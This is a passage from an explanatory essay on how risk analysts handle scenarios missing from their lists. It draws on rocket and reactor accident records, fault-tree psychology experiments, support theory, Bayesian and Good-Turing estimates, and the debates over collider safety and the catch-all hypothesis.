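| Space shuttle before flight 25 | about 5 | 80% |
| Atlas rocket | about 3 | 67% |
| US Army systems | about 3 | 67% |
| Delta rocket | about 1 | almost none |

High ratios do not last. Benjamin and colleagues found that the total chance of losing the vehicle typically halved after about 40 flights, because engineers removed each hidden cause as soon as they discovered it. This is a reliable way to complete a list, but it is expensive because engineers often discover a cause by losing a vehicle to it.

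The halving is only a rough pattern. By their own ratios, Delta was 1.7 times as risky at the start as at maturity, so its risk never halved. *Shuttle Risk Progression – Focus on Historical Risk Increases* (2013), a NASA follow-up, found that the shuttle's risk moved in steps and sometimes went up. The redesign after *Challenger* cut the risk by about 40 percent, according to Benjamin and colleagues. Years later, NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the external tank, as a federal directive required. More debris then hit the shuttle, and the risk of losing the crew rose by about 80 percent. Nobody had expected this. A list that is nearly complete for one version of a machine can become badly incomplete after a change that looks minor.

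### Three core melts in 15,000 reactor-years

Nuclear power's accident record can be compared with a published forecast. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 predicted one core melt in every 20,000 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year. When Benjamin and colleagues wrote, the world's commercial reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years and had three accidents in which a core melted: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is one per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the predicted rate. The first two happened within about 4,000 reactor-years, or one per 2,000. From these two rates, Benjamin and colleagues conclude that the total risk in 1975 was between four and ten times what the study predicted.

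They then separate the accidents by cause. Three Mile Island's core melted largely because of poor control-room instruments, which were not included in the study's estimate of how often emergency cooling would fail. At Chernobyl, the operators made kinds of mistakes that the risk analyses of the day did not cover. Only Fukushima, in their view, came from a known risk. One such accident in 15,000 reactor-years is close to the forecast, so the 1975 analysts' only error would have been leaving some dangers off their list.

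Three accidents are too few to give a precise estimate of the rate. At the predicted rate, 15,000 reactor-years should produce 0.75 core-melt accidents on average, and the chance of three or more is about 4 percent. The forecast was therefore probably too low, but a standard 95 percent interval for the true rate runs from slightly below the forecast to almost 12 times it. The figure of ten adds little, because anyone who picks a period containing two rare accidents will find a high rate.

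The ratio also depends on what is counted. The forecast was per reactor, and three reactors melted down at Fukushima. Counting melted cores instead of accidents gives five in 15,000 reactor-years, nearly seven times the forecast. On the other hand, the study estimated the risk of American reactors, so it is hardly fair to blame its analysts for a meltdown at a Soviet one.

Fukushima's label is also doubtful, given the tsunami calculation that TEPCO's executives had set aside. Benjamin and colleagues concede in a footnote that some people would call the accident an underappreciated risk, but reply that a single accident of this type could simply be bad luck. B. John Garrick, who defined risk with Stanley Kaplan in 1981, gives another reason for doubt in *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences* (2018). He blames the loss of cooling at one reactor on an incomplete understanding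 of how its safety valves would work under degraded conditions.

If Fukushima is not counted as a known risk, then no core melt in 15,000 reactor-years came from one. With a forecast of 0.75 accidents, zero is no more surprising than one, so the record cannot show how accurate the study was about the dangers it listed. The overall factor of four is more reliable because it does not depend on how the accidents are classified.

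Garrick said in the same address that the most prominent criticism of quantitative risk analysis is that the assessments are incomplete. But Garrick thinks much of the incompleteness is a choice. Analysts know how to include external events, accidents at several reactors at once and the recovery afterwards. They often don't, because the regulations don't require it and too many decision makers are satisfied with compliance.

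Experts also leave things out without choosing to. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives examples. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because nobody had kept their electrical cables apart, much as the hospital had run its pumps and alarm from one panel. The designers of the DC-10 airliner had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems. In both cases, other people could have looked at the design and asked about the gap. Psychologists have tested how well people notice such gaps.

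### A car that will not start

Baruch Fischhoff, who ran the hindsight experiments, tested this with two colleagues by showing people a fault tree, a diagram of the reasons why a car might fail to start (*Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein 2012, first published in 1978). The full tree had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, the engine and mischief such as vandalism. Each branch listed specific faults, such as lights left on or a cracked distributor cap. A seventh branch was labelled "All Other Problems", and the instructions warned that the named categories probably did not cover everything.

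The participants imagined 100 trips delayed because a car would not start, and estimated how many delays came from each branch. Ninety-three students saw the full tree. Another 29 saw a tree without the starting system, the ignition system and mischief, and 26 saw one without the battery, the fuel system and the engine.

Removing a cause of car trouble from a tree diagram does not make it less common, so its share should move to "all other problems". Students who saw the full tree attributed 19.5 percent of the delays to the starting system, 14.4 percent to ignition, 5.1 percent to mischief and 7.8 percent to other problems. Students whose tree left out the first three branches should therefore have attributed about 46.8 percent to other problems, but they attributed 14 percent. Most of the missing share went to the branches they could still see, and the battery's share rose from 26.4 to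 43.2 percent.

| Who judged, and what was missing from the tree | "Other" on the full tree | What "other" should have been | What it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students; starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students; battery, fuel system, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics; starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. Their results were somewhat better than that suggests. The branches missing from the mechanics' tree accounted for 38.1 percentage points, and they moved 15.5 of these, or about two-fifths, to "other". Students with the same tree moved about one-sixth. Still, the mechanics failed to notice most of a gap that included the whole ignition system, to which mechanics with the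 full tree attributed a quarter of all failures. The groups were small, with 13 mechanics on the full tree and 16 on the pruned one.

Fischhoff and colleagues repeated the experiment and also asked how likely a car was to fail to start for any reason. People who saw a pruned tree gave a lower answer than people who saw the full one. Blaming the battery too much may only lead a reader to order the wrong spare part. Underestimating the total is a more serious error for risk analysis, because the reader may decide that the machine is safe enough to use.

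Fischhoff and colleagues found that adding detail to the tree had little effect on people's estimates, but that splitting one branch into two made that branch seem more important. Whoever draws the tree therefore influences the estimates even without leaving anything out.

The figures in the column headed "What 'other' should have been" are estimates from a different group, not counts of real breakdowns. The experiment shows that people give inconsistent answers when the same problem comes with a shorter list, but not that the group with the longer list was right.

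### Why the missing causes get so little weight

The participants may not have thought of the missing causes. People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall or imagine examples, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. The word "ignition" brings spark plugs to mind, but "all other problems" brings very little to mind. Slovic and colleagues cite Robert Kates's work on flood plains, where people who managed property seemed to treat the worst recent flood as the largest loss worth worrying about and had trouble picturing a flood that had never occurred.

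Ambiguity could also account for the result. Someone who sees no ignition branch may think of a fouled spark plug and count it as an engine fault, so its share moves to another heading without anyone having forgotten it. Or the participants may have trusted the diagram. It would be reasonable, and hardly a bias, to assume that whoever drew it included the important causes and that whatever is left for "other" must be minor.

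Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, designed an experiment to separate the effects of availability, ambiguity and credibility. They varied how credible the story behind the tree was, separately examined which causes people could think of, and checked which branch people assigned each cause to. Availability was a broad problem, and ambiguity added to the underestimate wherever a tree's designers could not eliminate it. The participants had clear ideas of what a credible tree should look like, but Russo and Kolzow could trace none of the underestimate to credibility. Laurette Dubé-Rioux and J. Edward Russo had already argued for availability as the explanation in a 1988 study of hospitality managers.

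A warning such as "this list may be incomplete" is therefore unlikely to help much. The students had such a warning but not the missing causes themselves.

In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), people who knew more about the subject of a fault tree were more accurate and less biased than those who knew less, but they still gave too little weight to "all other problems".

Participants who came up with fewer reasons for failure gave more weight to "all other problems" than those who came up with many. Producing a long list feels difficult, and people seem to take the difficulty as a sign that there is not much left to find. In further experiments, this effect came from the less knowledgeable participants, who seemed to judge by how easily reasons came to mind, while the more knowledgeable judged by the reasons themselves. Asking novices to think of more causes could therefore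 make them less worried about what they have missed.

### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offer a general account of such results. They propose that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and not to the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. If s(A) is the support for description A and s(B) the support for the alternative B, the judged probability of A is

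P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

The crucial assumption concerns a description that someone "unpacks" into parts. If A covers two separate possibilities, A₁ and A₂, then

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

so naming the parts can add support but never remove it. In ordinary probability theory the two sides would always be equal.

Suppose the hospital's technician finds water in the basement and wonders whether the main pump has failed. The support is 6 for "the pump" and 4 for "something else", so the technician puts the probability of another cause at 4/10, or 40 percent. A colleague then mentions a burst pipe and a blocked drain. Each of these gets a support of 3, as do all the remaining causes together. The alternatives to the pump now have a total support of 9, which raises their probability to 9/15, or 60 percent, although nobody has learned anything new about the basement.

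Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, compare this to measuring a coastline, which comes out longer on a more detailed map. They tested the theory on 59 hospital doctors at Stanford University, who read about a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half estimated the probability of gastroenteritis, an ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a list that also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease.

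Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" an average probability of 50 percent. Doctors with the long list, which named some of those other possibilities, gave the same set a total of 69 percent on average, and their average for gastroenteritis was 16 percent instead of 31. Appendicitis is a well-known explanation for pain in that place, and any of these doctors could have thought of it.

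The formula allows a comparison with the car experiments. If the support for the two diagnoses on both lists stayed the same, naming three more diagnoses multiplied the support for everything else by about 2.2. The same calculation gives about 2.9 for the mechanics. For the students it gives 5.4 with one pruned tree and 5.3 with the other, even though the missing branches were quite different. The tasks differ too much for a strict ranking, but the pattern fits the finding that knowledge reduces the bias without removing it.

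Forgetting cannot be the whole explanation. Redelmeier and colleagues gave 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv the case of a 67-year-old man with a heart attack. Each physician judged the probability of just one of four outcomes: dying in hospital, dying after discharge but within a year, living one to ten years, or living longer than that. These outcomes cover every possibility, so the average answers should have added up to 100 percent, but they added up to 164 percent. No physician can have forgotten that a patient might live another five years. Redelmeier and colleagues conclude that naming a possibility also draws attention to it, even when people have not forgotten it.

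They considered whether the physicians had taken being asked about an outcome as a hint that it was likely. But the physicians knew that colleagues were judging other outcomes. Also, 149 medical students each judged either the man's chance of surviving his stay in hospital or his chance of dying there, and the averages were 78 and 21 percent, which add up to 99. If people inflated whatever they were asked about, this total would also have been well above 100.

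Together, the experiments favour availability as the explanation for the bias, if the term covers attention as well as memory. Ambiguous categories add to the bias, and there is little evidence that trust in the list's author explains it.

Support theory does not imply that longer lists give more accurate estimates. In Tel Aviv, all four groups gave estimates above the frequencies reported in the medical literature, which suggests that naming an outcome can push its judged probability well above the real one. Slovic and colleagues make a similar point about public debate, where merely discussing a remote hazard may make it seem more likely, whatever the evidence shows. An analyst who leaves "everything else" as a single category is likely to underestimate its probability, but splitting it into ten frightening scenarios may produce an overestimate.

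The wording of a list can also change what people do. In another test by Redelmeier and colleagues, 148 medical students read about a woman with lupus who had a fever and a headache. All of them read that many diagnoses were possible. Half saw only sinusitis mentioned as an example, and 20 percent of them recommended a CT scan of the head. The other half saw sinusitis and four more serious conditions, and 32 percent of them recommended the scan.

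People tend to make their ranges too narrow, so giving a wide range in place of a single figure may not cover what analysts have missed. Slovic and colleagues report that when people give limits they are 98 percent sure contain the true value, the value lies outside them 20 to 50 percent of the time instead of 2 percent. In one study, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could get before the clay under it gave way, each giving a range that should have had an even chance of containing the actual height. None of the seven ranges contained it. The Reactor Safety Study used the same kind of procedure to set the error bands on its core-melt estimate. The group that reviewed the study in 1978 was certain that the bands were too narrow, though it could not say by how much.

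## Putting a probability on scenarios nobody has listed

Kaplan and Garrick answered their critic by proposing a row labelled "other", a residual category that contains every scenario the rest of the list leaves out, so a list with this row is logically complete. They admit that this looks like a trick, but they think it helps because it replaces an emotional question about the things nobody has thought of with the quantitative question of what probability the residual category should have.

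They would answer that as they would for any other row, by asking what evidence there is. They point out that analysts always have at least one piece of evidence, which is that no scenario in the residual category has happened yet, because if it had, it would have its own row. Analysts can use Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, to work out how much this clean record should reassure them.

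### What a clean record is worth

Kaplan and Garrick do not work out a figure, but the calculation is short. Let λ be the yearly rate at which unlisted scenarios occur. Suppose that nobody has any idea what the rate is, so every value is equally plausible at the start, which statisticians call a flat prior. If the scenarios occur at random, the chance of getting through T years without one is e^(−λT). Multiplying the prior by this chance, and rescaling so that the total is 1, gives the revised distribution:

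p(λ | no events in T years) = T e^(−λT)

The mean of this distribution is 1/T. The probability that the rate exceeds some value u is e^(−uT), which drops to 5 percent when uT is about 3. An analyst can therefore be 95 percent sure that the rate is below 3/T.

Suppose the hospital has run its pumps for 30 years without a flood from an unlisted cause. The mean rate of such floods is then one in 30 years, and the 95 percent upper limit is one in 10 years. These figures are not much help with a table in which the deep flood has a probability of one in 1,000. To be 95 percent sure that unlisted floods are rarer than that, the hospital would need 3,000 years without one. For a rate below one in 100,000 years, it would need 300,000 years.

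Pooling the records of many plants shortens the wait, but not enough. The Reactor Safety Study predicted one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. Showing with 95 percent confidence that accidents from unlisted causes are rarer than this would take 60,000 reactor-years without one. That is four times the world's total experience when Benjamin and colleagues counted it.

These estimates are high partly because the flat prior unrealistically gives the same weight to a rate of between 1,000 and 1,001 floods a year as to a rate of between zero and one. But a common alternative that favours low rates only halves the mean and lowers the limit to about 1.9/T.

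The hospital could instead start from what its engineer knows about the building. Suppose the engineer sees a 10 percent chance that it has a hidden fault, like the shared electrical panel, that would cause a flood once in 200 years, and a 90 percent chance that unlisted floods come only once in 100,000 years. Thirty dry years reduce the 10 percent to 8.7 percent. The drop is small because a building with the hidden fault still has an 86 percent chance of staying dry that long. It would take about 480 dry years to bring the figure down to 1 percent. A clean record is good evidence against frequent surprises, but it does little to change an analyst's estimate of rare ones.

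### A count that is always zero

The residual category's record is also empty by construction, because each surprise gets its own row after it happens. If the panel fault floods the basement in year 12, somebody adds a row for panel faults, and the number of events in the residual category goes back to zero. This would happen whether surprises came once a century or every spring, so the zero can't be used to distinguish the two.

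Kaplan and Garrick could correctly reply that the causes still in the category have not happened, but there may be a great many of them. If reactors had 1,000 hidden causes of core melt, each with a rate of one in a million reactor-years, together they would cause one accident in 1,000 reactor-years. Over 15,000 reactor-years there would be about 15 accidents, nearly all from different causes, and the analysts would give each cause a row. The roughly 985 causes left in the category would go on producing accidents at almost the old rate. An analyst who entered a count of zero and a flat prior for them would get a mean of one in 15,000 reactor-years, which is too low by a factor of about 15.

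It's better to freeze the list on some date and count every later event missing from it. Benjamin and colleagues classify the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl as having causes outside the Reactor Safety Study's list. With a flat prior, k events in T years give a mean annual rate of (k + 1)/T, so two accidents in 15,000 reactor-years give one in 5,000. Resetting the count to zero would have given one in 15,000 from the same history. The drawback of a frozen list is that it describes an old system, because engineers usually change the machine in response to the surprises being counted.

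A new system has no record, so T is zero and the flat prior has no mean. Analysts can use records from similar systems, as Kaplan and Garrick recommend for ordinary events such as turbine trips, but those records are least informative about whatever is new in the design. A change to an old system raises the same problem on a smaller scale. The shuttle had flown for many years when NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam, but those years provided no evidence about foam applied without it.

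Every row needs a consequence as well as a probability, but the residual category has no single consequence, because "other" covers both a blocked drain and the collapse of the building. If the hospital assigns it the damage of a deep flood, $500,000, then a mean rate of one in 30 years adds about $16,700 to the expected annual loss, compared with $860 from all the listed rows. The hospital could estimate a separate rate for each level of damage. But it has never had a loss of $5 million or $50 million from an unlisted cause, so its record gives the same limit of 3/T for both, and the risk curve would stay flat however large the loss.

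### Causes seen only once

There is a way to learn about unseen causes from those that have already appeared. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the central idea to Alan Turing. The two had worked together on German codes during the Second World War. Good-Turing estimation uses the number of types that have turned up exactly once to estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a new type:

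P(new type) ≈ n₁ / N

Here N is the number of observations and n₁ is the number of types seen once. Suppose a service company has recorded 200 pump failures at similar hospitals. Some causes, such as flat batteries, appear dozens of times, while 14 appear only once. The estimated probability that the next failure will have a cause not in the records is 14/200, or 7 percent.

To see why this works, suppose one failure is removed from the records. Its cause would be new to someone who had only the other 199 if it appears nowhere else, which is true for 14 of the 200 failures. The next failure relates to the full records in much the same way, so the chance that its cause will be new is about 14 in 200. The method also gives a rate if the number of causes seen once is divided by the years of observation instead of the number of failures. In the imaginary case of the 1,000 hidden causes, 15 causes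 each seen once in 15,000 reactor-years give the correct rate of one per 1,000 reactor-years.

The argument holds only if the next failure, like the earlier ones, is an independent draw from the same set of causes with the same probabilities. Engineers routinely violate this condition by removing causes that have done damage. Manufacturers may also introduce new causes with every new model. And with a sample of only 200, the 7 percent could be off by two or three percentage points.

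People also have to agree on what counts as the same cause. If the three core-melt accidents all had different causes, the formula gives 3/3, which would make the next accident certain to be of a new type. An analyst who groups Three Mile Island and Fukushima together as losses of cooling gets 1/3, and one who classes all three as "failure of safety systems under unusual conditions" gets zero. These choices matter less with hundreds of records and some agreed categories.

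Even where the conditions hold, the 7 percent is a share of failures and doesn't indicate how much damage a new cause would do. The new cause might be a worn bearing or something that disables both pumps at once. A catastrophe that ends the record-keeping cannot appear in the record, so the method cannot estimate its probability.

### Working back from the total

Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, estimate the risk from unlisted scenarios without counting them. They start with a belief about how often the whole system fails for any reason and subtract the part that analysts have explained. Both had worked with Allan Benjamin on the ratios of total to known risk for rockets and reactors.

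In their fault trees, each "or" gate gets an extra branch labelled "unknown failure causes". Let P_K be the probability of failure from known causes, P_U the probability from unknown causes and P_T the total. If known and unknown causes are independent, then

P_T = P_K + P_U − P_K P_U

where the last term avoids counting a case twice if both kinds of cause are present. Rearranging gives the unknown part:

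P_U = (P_T − P_K) / (1 − P_K)

If the analysts find a known risk of 0.1 and people familiar with such systems would expect a total of 0.3, the unknown risk is 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. Everett and Dezfuli also run the calculation with a spread around each figure and get a mean of 0.23.

They justify independence by arguing that engineers have studied the known causes well enough to recognise anything related to them. This is doubtful, because a disaster can come from an unexpected combination of familiar faults, as Deepwater Horizon and the hospital's alarm show. But assuming independence makes little difference to the result. The unknown risk would be 0.2 if known and unknown causes never struck together, and 0.3 if known causes struck only when unknown ones did too.

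The belief about the total risk matters far more. The failure rates of launch vehicles have historically levelled off at around one in 200 launches, so Everett and Dezfuli think it reasonable to doubt that a new rocket will do better than, say, one in 500. Suppose its makers calculate a risk of one in 10,000 but believe the total is one in 500. The formula gives an unknown risk of 0.0019, or 95 percent of the total. If they reduce the known risks until the calculated figure is one in a million, the unknown risk becomes 0.0020. In both cases, the unknown risk is almost equal to the total they assumed.

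An analysis may also produce a known risk higher than the experts' estimate of the total, which would make the unknown risk negative. Everett and Dezfuli therefore use the analysis to revise the experts' estimate. They introduce a completeness factor, the share of the total risk that an analysis finds, and set it at 0.3 on average in their example. A known risk of 0.1 then suggests a total of about 0.33. This factor is the inverse of Benjamin and colleagues' ratio, so it would be about 0.2 for the early shuttle and 1 for Delta. The makers of a new rocket would have to decide whether theirs was more like the early shuttle or Delta.

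Everett and Dezfuli expect the objection that their method asks analysts for beliefs nobody can support. They make the good point that an ordinary PRA also assumes something about completeness, namely that the analysts have found everything, and that this is "the most optimistic assumption possible". Their method also has a practical advantage, because each successful flight can lower its estimate of unknown risk but barely affects a standard PRA.

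They are less convincing when they claim that someone with no belief about the total has no reason to suspect unknown causes. The car experiments and the accident records give reason to suspect that almost any list of causes is incomplete, including the list for a machine unlike any whose failure rate is known. The method suits systems that evolve gradually from earlier ones, as Everett and Dezfuli say most engineered systems do.

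### When the argument is wrong

For some catastrophes there is no known failure rate, and the only evidence of safety is a scientific argument. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) consider a report that puts the probability of such a catastrophe at one in a billion. They call it naive for a reader to adopt that figure, because it is correct only if the argument behind it is sound, and arguments that look sound are wrong far more often than one time in a billion.

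Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. The report gives P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. The reader needs P(X), which has two parts:

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A)

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, and a reader gives its argument only a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed. Suppose also that if the argument were flawed, the probability of the catastrophe would be one in 1,000. The case where the argument is sound contributes almost exactly one in a billion to the reader's probability, and the case where it is flawed contributes 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The reader's probability should therefore be just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

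The correction matters only when the reported probability is tiny. It might raise an estimate of 10 percent to 10.001 percent, a negligible change. Doubt about an argument could in principle lower a probability as well as raise it, but an estimate of one in a billion can fall by at most one in a billion.

An error rate of one in 1,000 is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model of biomedical publishing suggesting that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Medical staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, get about 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong.

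Ord and colleagues look for flaws in three places: the calculation, the model and the underlying theory. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 to a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. They class the lithium-7 mistake at Castle Bravo as a failure of the model. Their example of a failure of theory is Lord Kelvin, who used the flow of heat out of the Earth to estimate that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. Radioactive decay supplies some of that heat, but physicists had not yet discovered radioactivity. Even with perfect arithmetic, his estimate would have been too low by a factor of more than a hundred.

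Their main case is particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened on Long Island in 2000, some people worried that it might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert the whole Earth into the same kind of matter. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have been producing similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years, and stars have survived. One influential analysis used an argument of about 30 steps to put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of being flawed, more than a million times the reported risk.

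In 2005, five years after RHIC began running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the safety case. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because any observers would be on a planet that had survived, even if planets often imploded. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this effect and estimated the risk at below one in a trillion per year.

The main worry about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva was black holes. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano concluded in 2008 that there was no significant risk, but they gave no probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that physicists had published no such figure, but that Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. No human argument is reliable enough to support that number. If there is a one in 10,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a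 one in a million chance that the LHC would then destroy the Earth, the probability of destruction through a flawed argument is 10⁻¹⁰, which is 10³⁰ times as large as 10⁻⁴⁰.

Ord and colleagues also work backwards from an acceptable risk to find how low the probability of disaster would have to be if the safety argument were flawed. Suppose society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the overall probability of disaster would have to be below 1.5 in 10 million. If the argument has a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw must then be below 0.15 percent. They say few would dispute that "we really have very little idea" of this probability, and that putting it so low without a substantive argument would be overly bold.

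This is the weakest step in their case. An error in a proof of safety leaves the machine as safe as it was and returns readers to the estimate they would have made without the proof. For many physicists, that estimate would have been well below 0.15 percent. The RHIC episode is slight evidence against their case, since the safety argument was flawed but the corrected bound was lower than the old one. At Castle Bravo, however, the error was what made the explosion so large. The LHC has run for more than a decade without harm, but that does not resolve the disagreement either. By the 3/T rule, ten years without harm show only that the yearly risk is below 30 percent, and Tegmark and Bostrom's point weakens even that.

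The formula suggests that adding an independent second argument helps a great deal, because both would have to fail. Two arguments that each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed have a one in a million chance of both being flawed, provided that they don't share a mistake. Giddings and Mangano used three arguments: black holes should evaporate, any that didn't should be unable to shed their electric charge, and if both of these claims were wrong, the survival of dense stars would still show that dangerous black holes do not form. Ord and colleagues praise this structure, although all three arguments rely on the physics of the day.

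They also apply the formula to their own argument. If there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and that people should take reports at face value, the estimate for the report with the one-in-a-billion figure becomes 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in 10 million. This is still a hundred times the report's figure.

### The catch-all hypothesis

Philosophers and statisticians call the residual category the catch-all hypothesis, a name from Abner Shimony's *Scientific inference* (1970). Bayes' theorem requires a complete set of hypotheses, and adding "none of the above" completes any set. The theorem also requires a likelihood for each hypothesis, meaning the probability of seeing the evidence if that hypothesis is true, and this is hard to specify for the catch-all.

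Suppose the hospital's technician finds water in the basement and gives a 60 percent probability to pump failure, 30 percent to a burst water main and 10 percent to something else. A test then shows that the water is salty. Groundwater and mains water are rarely salty in that area, perhaps one time in a hundred. The new probability of "something else" depends on how likely salty water would be if the cause were neither of the two listed. If that likelihood is also one in a hundred, the probability stays at 10 percent. If it's one in two, the probability rises to 85 percent. The technician cannot choose between these likelihoods without thinking of particular causes, and any cause the technician thinks of is no longer part of "something else".

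The statisticians L. J. Savage and George Barnard argued about this in a discussion published in 1962, which Deborah Mayo transcribes in *G.A. Barnard* (2014). Savage held that one can always complete a list of hypotheses by adding "something else", whose probability is poorly defined but usually very small. Barnard asked for the probability that a penny comes up heads given "something else", and answered that nobody knows. When Dennis Lindley called the probability of the unlisted hypotheses ε, mathematicians' usual letter for a tiny quantity, Barnard replied that ε could be anything up to 1 and that "choice of letter has an emotional significance".

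Salmon (1990), in *The Appraisal of Theories*, agrees with Barnard that the likelihood cannot be estimated, because that would require predicting the future history of science. Salmon therefore compares only the named theories with each other. Dividing Bayes' theorem for one theory by Bayes' theorem for another cancels every term that contains the catch-all. The technician can say that pump failure is twice as likely as a burst main, both before and after the salt test, whatever "something else" might be.

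That is enough for a scientist choosing between two theories, but a risk analyst needs the total probability. Knowing that one cause of flooding is twice as likely as another is little help if a third, unnamed cause is more likely than both. Shimony suggested not assigning the catch-all a numerical probability. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New theory about old evidence*, develop a version of this in which the catch-all gets a set of probabilities instead of one, because its only content is the denial of everything on the list.

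Their example shows how badly a comparison of named hypotheses can mislead. A food inspector orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each for salmonella. In a careful kitchen, one dish in 100 would be infected, and in a careless one, 20 in 100. All five tests are positive. The probability of that result is 0.01⁵ in a careful kitchen and 0.2⁵ in a careless one, so it favours carelessness by 3.2 million to one. But five positives are improbable even in a careless kitchen, at about one in 3,000, so the inspector suspects that the test strips are contaminated. When an observation is unlikely under every listed hypothesis, that suggests the list is missing something, even if nobody can calculate the probability that it is.

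The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that scientists should expect to be in this position often, because they have repeatedly failed to think of theories that fitted the evidence they had and that later scientists came to accept. He calls these theories "unconceived alternatives". *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* describes the problem as a challenge to reasoning by elimination, in which people rule out the available theories until one is left. Engineers reason this way in a safety case when they rule out every failure they can think of and conclude that the system is safe. Stanford's history is a reason to think that ε is not always tiny, but it doesn't give a value of ε for a particular reactor.

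### What happens when someone thinks of a new possibility

Economists have studied how people should revise their probabilities when they discover a possibility that was not on their list. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose that the probabilities of all the old possibilities should shrink by the same proportion to make room for the new one. Suppose the technician had considered only pump failure and a burst main, at two-thirds and one-third, and then remembers that the hospital's water softener has a tank of brine. If the technician gives the tank 70 percent, a figure the rule does not determine, pump failure drops to 20 percent and the burst main to 10, which keeps their ratio at two to one.

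The rule is also too strict in some cases. If leaking brine would corrode the pump, someone who remembers the tank should raise the probability of pump failure relative to that of a burst main. Steele and Stefánsson offer counterexamples in *Beyond Uncertainty*. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson defends the ordinary Bayesian approach with a catch-all, in which someone who thinks of the brine tank has only learned to divide "something else" more finely.

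In that first theory, people never expect to be surprised again, however often they have been surprised before. Karni and Vierø correct this in *Awareness of Unawareness* (2014) by adding "none of the above" to the possible consequences of an action. They imagine a patient choosing between an established medicine, whose side effects would have appeared by now, and a new one that did better in tests. The patient can assign a probability to an unforeseen side effect of the new medicine. The patient can also assign a value to the unknown, which will be low if they fear it and high if they find it exciting.

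This fills the gap that Kaplan and Garrick left when they gave the residual category no consequence. But the probability and the value come from the choices a person would make, so they describe that person's attitude, and a reckless patient can satisfy the theory as fully as a timid one.

The theory also allows the residual category to grow after a discovery. Each region explorers mapped left less of the Earth to discover, but the discovery of the structure of DNA raised questions that nobody had been able to ask before. An accident can likewise shrink or enlarge the residual category. The hospital that finds its panel fault may have found its only shared weakness, or it may have learned that nobody ever checked how the building's systems depend on one another. In the second case, its engineers would be right to raise their estimate of unlisted risk, even though the list is now longer.

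Steele and Stefánsson argue that people can learn where to expect such surprises without knowing what they will be. One of their examples is solar radiation management, the proposal to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, whose supporters admit that its global effects are beyond present scientific knowledge. The residual category clearly deserves more weight for this proposal than for a new model of pump, and ranking cases in this way is often enough to decide where to be careful.

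### Which cases allow a number

Records of similar systems that have failed many times, from many causes, provide some evidence for the probability of unlisted scenarios. Such records exist for pumps and rockets. The makers of a new rocket may disagree about whether unknown causes will destroy one launch in 50 or one in 200, but one in a million would be plainly wrong.

Two surprises in 15,000 reactor-years give a mean estimate of one in 5,000 per reactor-year, with a 95 percent range from about one in 24,000 to one in 2,100. The range shifts if Fukushima counts as a third surprise. The estimate is precise enough to show that unlisted causes deserve as much attention as listed ones, but not to certify that a particular plant meets a limit of one in 100,000.

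Very small probabilities are sometimes justified. Ord and colleagues note that running a lottery requires predicting probabilities below one in a million. Those predictions are justified because people designed the lottery machine to make every outcome equally likely, they can test it as often as they like, and the argument from the machine to the odds takes only one or two steps. None of this is true of a collider or any other hazard that could occur only once. For such hazards, a reader can use the formula for flawed arguments to show that a reported probability of one in a billion reflects far too much confidence, but the replacement estimate is only as reliable as the reader's guess about how likely the catastrophe is if the argument fails.

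Kaplan and Garrick held that two rational people with identical evidence must assess a risk identically. But a system with no history provides almost no evidence about its residual category of unlisted scenarios, so the two would have to agree before seeing any. One might put the category's probability at one in a thousand and the other at one in a million, and a century without an accident would hardly bring their estimates closer.

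## Unknown risks in estimates of human extinction

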